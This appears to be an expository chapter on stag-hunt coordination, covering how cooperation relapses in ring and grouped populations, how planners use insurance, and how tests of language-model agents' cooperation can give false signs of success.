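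Suppose 100 agents sit in a ring, play their two neighbours, and revise their choices one at a time in random order. If one agent slips to hare, each of its neighbours sees one stag hunter and one hare hunter, so each will switch to hare when it next revises. The agent that slipped still sees two stag hunters and will go back to stag if it revises first. Two times out of three, a neighbour revises first, which leaves two adjacent hare hunters that keep each other hunting hare. The patch then grows at both ends until it covers the ring after about 50 rounds.

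If each agent slips once in 10,000 revisions, a slip that spreads occurs after about 150 rounds on average. In a ring of 1,000 agents, it would occur after about 15 rounds, because more agents can start the relapse. The well-mixed population would relapse only if 34 agents slipped at once, which would practically never happen at this rate.

Local relapses take longer to occur when agents have more neighbours. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) reviews the general result for rings. If each agent has k neighbours on either side, k adjacent slips can be enough to spread the risk-dominant action, so the wait is at most of order 1/ε^k, whatever the population size. In a well-mixed population, all-stag could become the long-run outcome if agents made mistakes less often in all-stag than in all-hare. That difference doesn't help on a large ring, where a few slips are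 enough to leave all-stag but the number needed to leave all-hare grows with the ring.

Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* finds the same contrast in other networks. The risk-dominant action spreads slowly through well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly through poorly connected ones.

A population can also relapse one group at a time. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) shows that change is faster when it can happen in small steps between intermediate steady states. Suppose 100 agents with a 10% slip rate are split into ten separate groups of ten. Each group needs only 4 slips in the same round to leave all-stag and almost never returns, so after 200 rounds only about 8% of the groups would still be hunting stag. If the 100 agents mixed freely, they would almost certainly all still be hunting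 stag, apart from occasional slips.

A planner can protect a ring by keeping the tipping point below one half. With permanent insurance of 1.1, the tipping point is 47%, so an agent with one neighbour hunting hare keeps hunting stag, and a single slip no longer spreads. The insurance costs almost nothing while slips are rare.

### Measuring choices and outcomes separately

Hunts can fail even if the agents still choose stag. Liu and colleagues tested this in groups of five copies of one language model by reversing the actions of designated agents, changing stag to hare and hare to stag. The agents chose in turn, and a hunt succeeded if at least three hunted stag. The reversed action counted in the hunt and appeared in the transcript the other agents saw, with a new justification the same model wrote to match. Nobody told the agents about the reversals.

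| | 20% of agents reversed | 80% of agents reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts that would succeed by the agents' own choices | 97% | 78% |
| Hunts that succeeded as executed | 97% | 12% |

Most of the collapse follows from the number of choices reversed. When all five agents choose stag, reversing one choice leaves four hunting stag, which is enough to succeed, but reversing four leaves only one, and the hunt fails. The 12% of hunts that succeeded at the highest level did so because at least two of the reversed agents had chosen hare.

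A planner who saw only the outcomes might conclude that the agents had given up on stag and offer a subsidy. With four of the five reversed, getting everyone to choose stag would make every hunt fail. The planner should instead repair whatever is changing the actions, such as a faulty tool or a bad update. A planner who logged only the choices would see 78% success and miss the failure. At that level, the unreversed agents earned 1.44 per round, less than the 2 they could have earned from hare. The same choices would have earned them 3.03 if the program had carried them out faithfully.

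The agents' choices got worse as reversals increased, but the design makes it hard to say why. Every group of five had at least one reversed agent, so there is no matched baseline without reversals, and the study tested some combinations of conditions more than others. Each reversal also changed both what the other agents saw and what counted in the hunt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of misleading reports from that of failed hunts.

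### False signs of success

#### Payments that are still running

Insurance and penalties cost a planner almost nothing when everyone hunts stag, so cooperation may still depend on them even when the planner is spending nothing. Baumann and colleagues tested a prisoner's dilemma in which payments shrank towards zero as defection became rare, but cooperation collapsed when they turned off the planning agent.

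A standing offer of insurance also makes the basin look larger than it would be without the offer. Among 100 agents, cooperation survives 49 flips with insurance of 1 and 33 without it. To find out whether cooperation can last without insurance, the planner has to end the offer itself before running the flip test. If the planner intends to keep the insurance, the test with insurance is the relevant one.

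#### A split population with a rising share of stag

The share of agents hunting stag can rise while the agents become worse off. This happens in Mohammadi and colleagues' split population, where only the risk-seeking 30% hunt stag.

The planner can detect this by tracking the average payoff and each agent's choices. If the same 30 of 100 agents hunt stag in every round and nobody else has switched, the share will probably not rise without another intervention. A 30% share could also mean that every agent hunts stag 30% of the time, and the planner can't tell the two cases apart from the total alone.

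#### Success with one model family

Copies of one model can cooperate perfectly because they share a habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave groups of six language-model agents 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. If a group fell short, its members lost the units they had kept with a known probability. When that probability is at least 50% but below 100%, contributing equal shares and contributing nothing are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt that requires every hunter.

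Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still reach the target with Qwen as a partner because they contributed more than they had to.

Gemini also contributed its usual amount when the risk was zero and contributing could only lower its payoff, so its perfect record with copies of itself wasn't evidence that it was responding to the incentives. Testers can expose this problem by replacing one agent with a different model, then pairing the original model with scripted partners that always hunt stag or always hunt hare. An agent that responds to its partners should choose differently with each kind.

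#### Friendly starting states

A population that starts with 80% stag hunters will reach all-stag without any intervention, so its success is weak evidence that the intervention works from all-hare. A better test starts from many different points and reports how often the population reaches all-stag. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) estimates basin sizes this way from 100,000 starting points.

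Language models often start out cooperative. Nearly all the models El Mir and colleagues tested chose stag in the first round, and Liu and colleagues' prompt told agents that their goal was to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. A planner can make the starting conditions less favorable to cooperation by showing the agents a history of failed hunts.

Tests should also vary the wording of the prompt. In one of El Mir and colleagues' tests, all four models hunted stag together in 100% of rounds when each saw only its neighbours' words but didn't know that anything was hidden. When the prompt described the restriction, they did so in only 5% of rounds. That prompt also asked whether it was safe to cooperate, which may have caused some of the drop.

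#### Payoffs that have drifted into a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose everyone hunts stag while the payoff for deserting a stag hunter slowly rises. The stag share may stay at 100%, but the basin shrinks:

| Payoff for hare against stag | Tipping point | Flips that 100 agents survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 33 |
| 3.5 | 80% | 19 |
| 3.9 | 95% | 4 |
| above 4 | none | 0 |

Repeating the flip test at regular intervals would show the change before cooperation collapsed. A smaller test is to flip five agents to hare and compare their earnings with those of the stag hunters. In the running example, the five earn 2.95 each per round and the stag hunters earn 3.8. If hunting hare against a stag hunter earns 5, the five earn 4.85 each and the stag hunters will start to copy them.

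For language-model agents, the planner can also estimate the whole payoff table from what the agents earn in play. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) does this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma between agents with three different personas, then applies replicator dynamics to the measured payoffs to find the basins of attraction. In most of the samples, letting the agents communicate replaced several competing basins with a single one. A planner who uses only the payoffs written in the prompt would miss this change.
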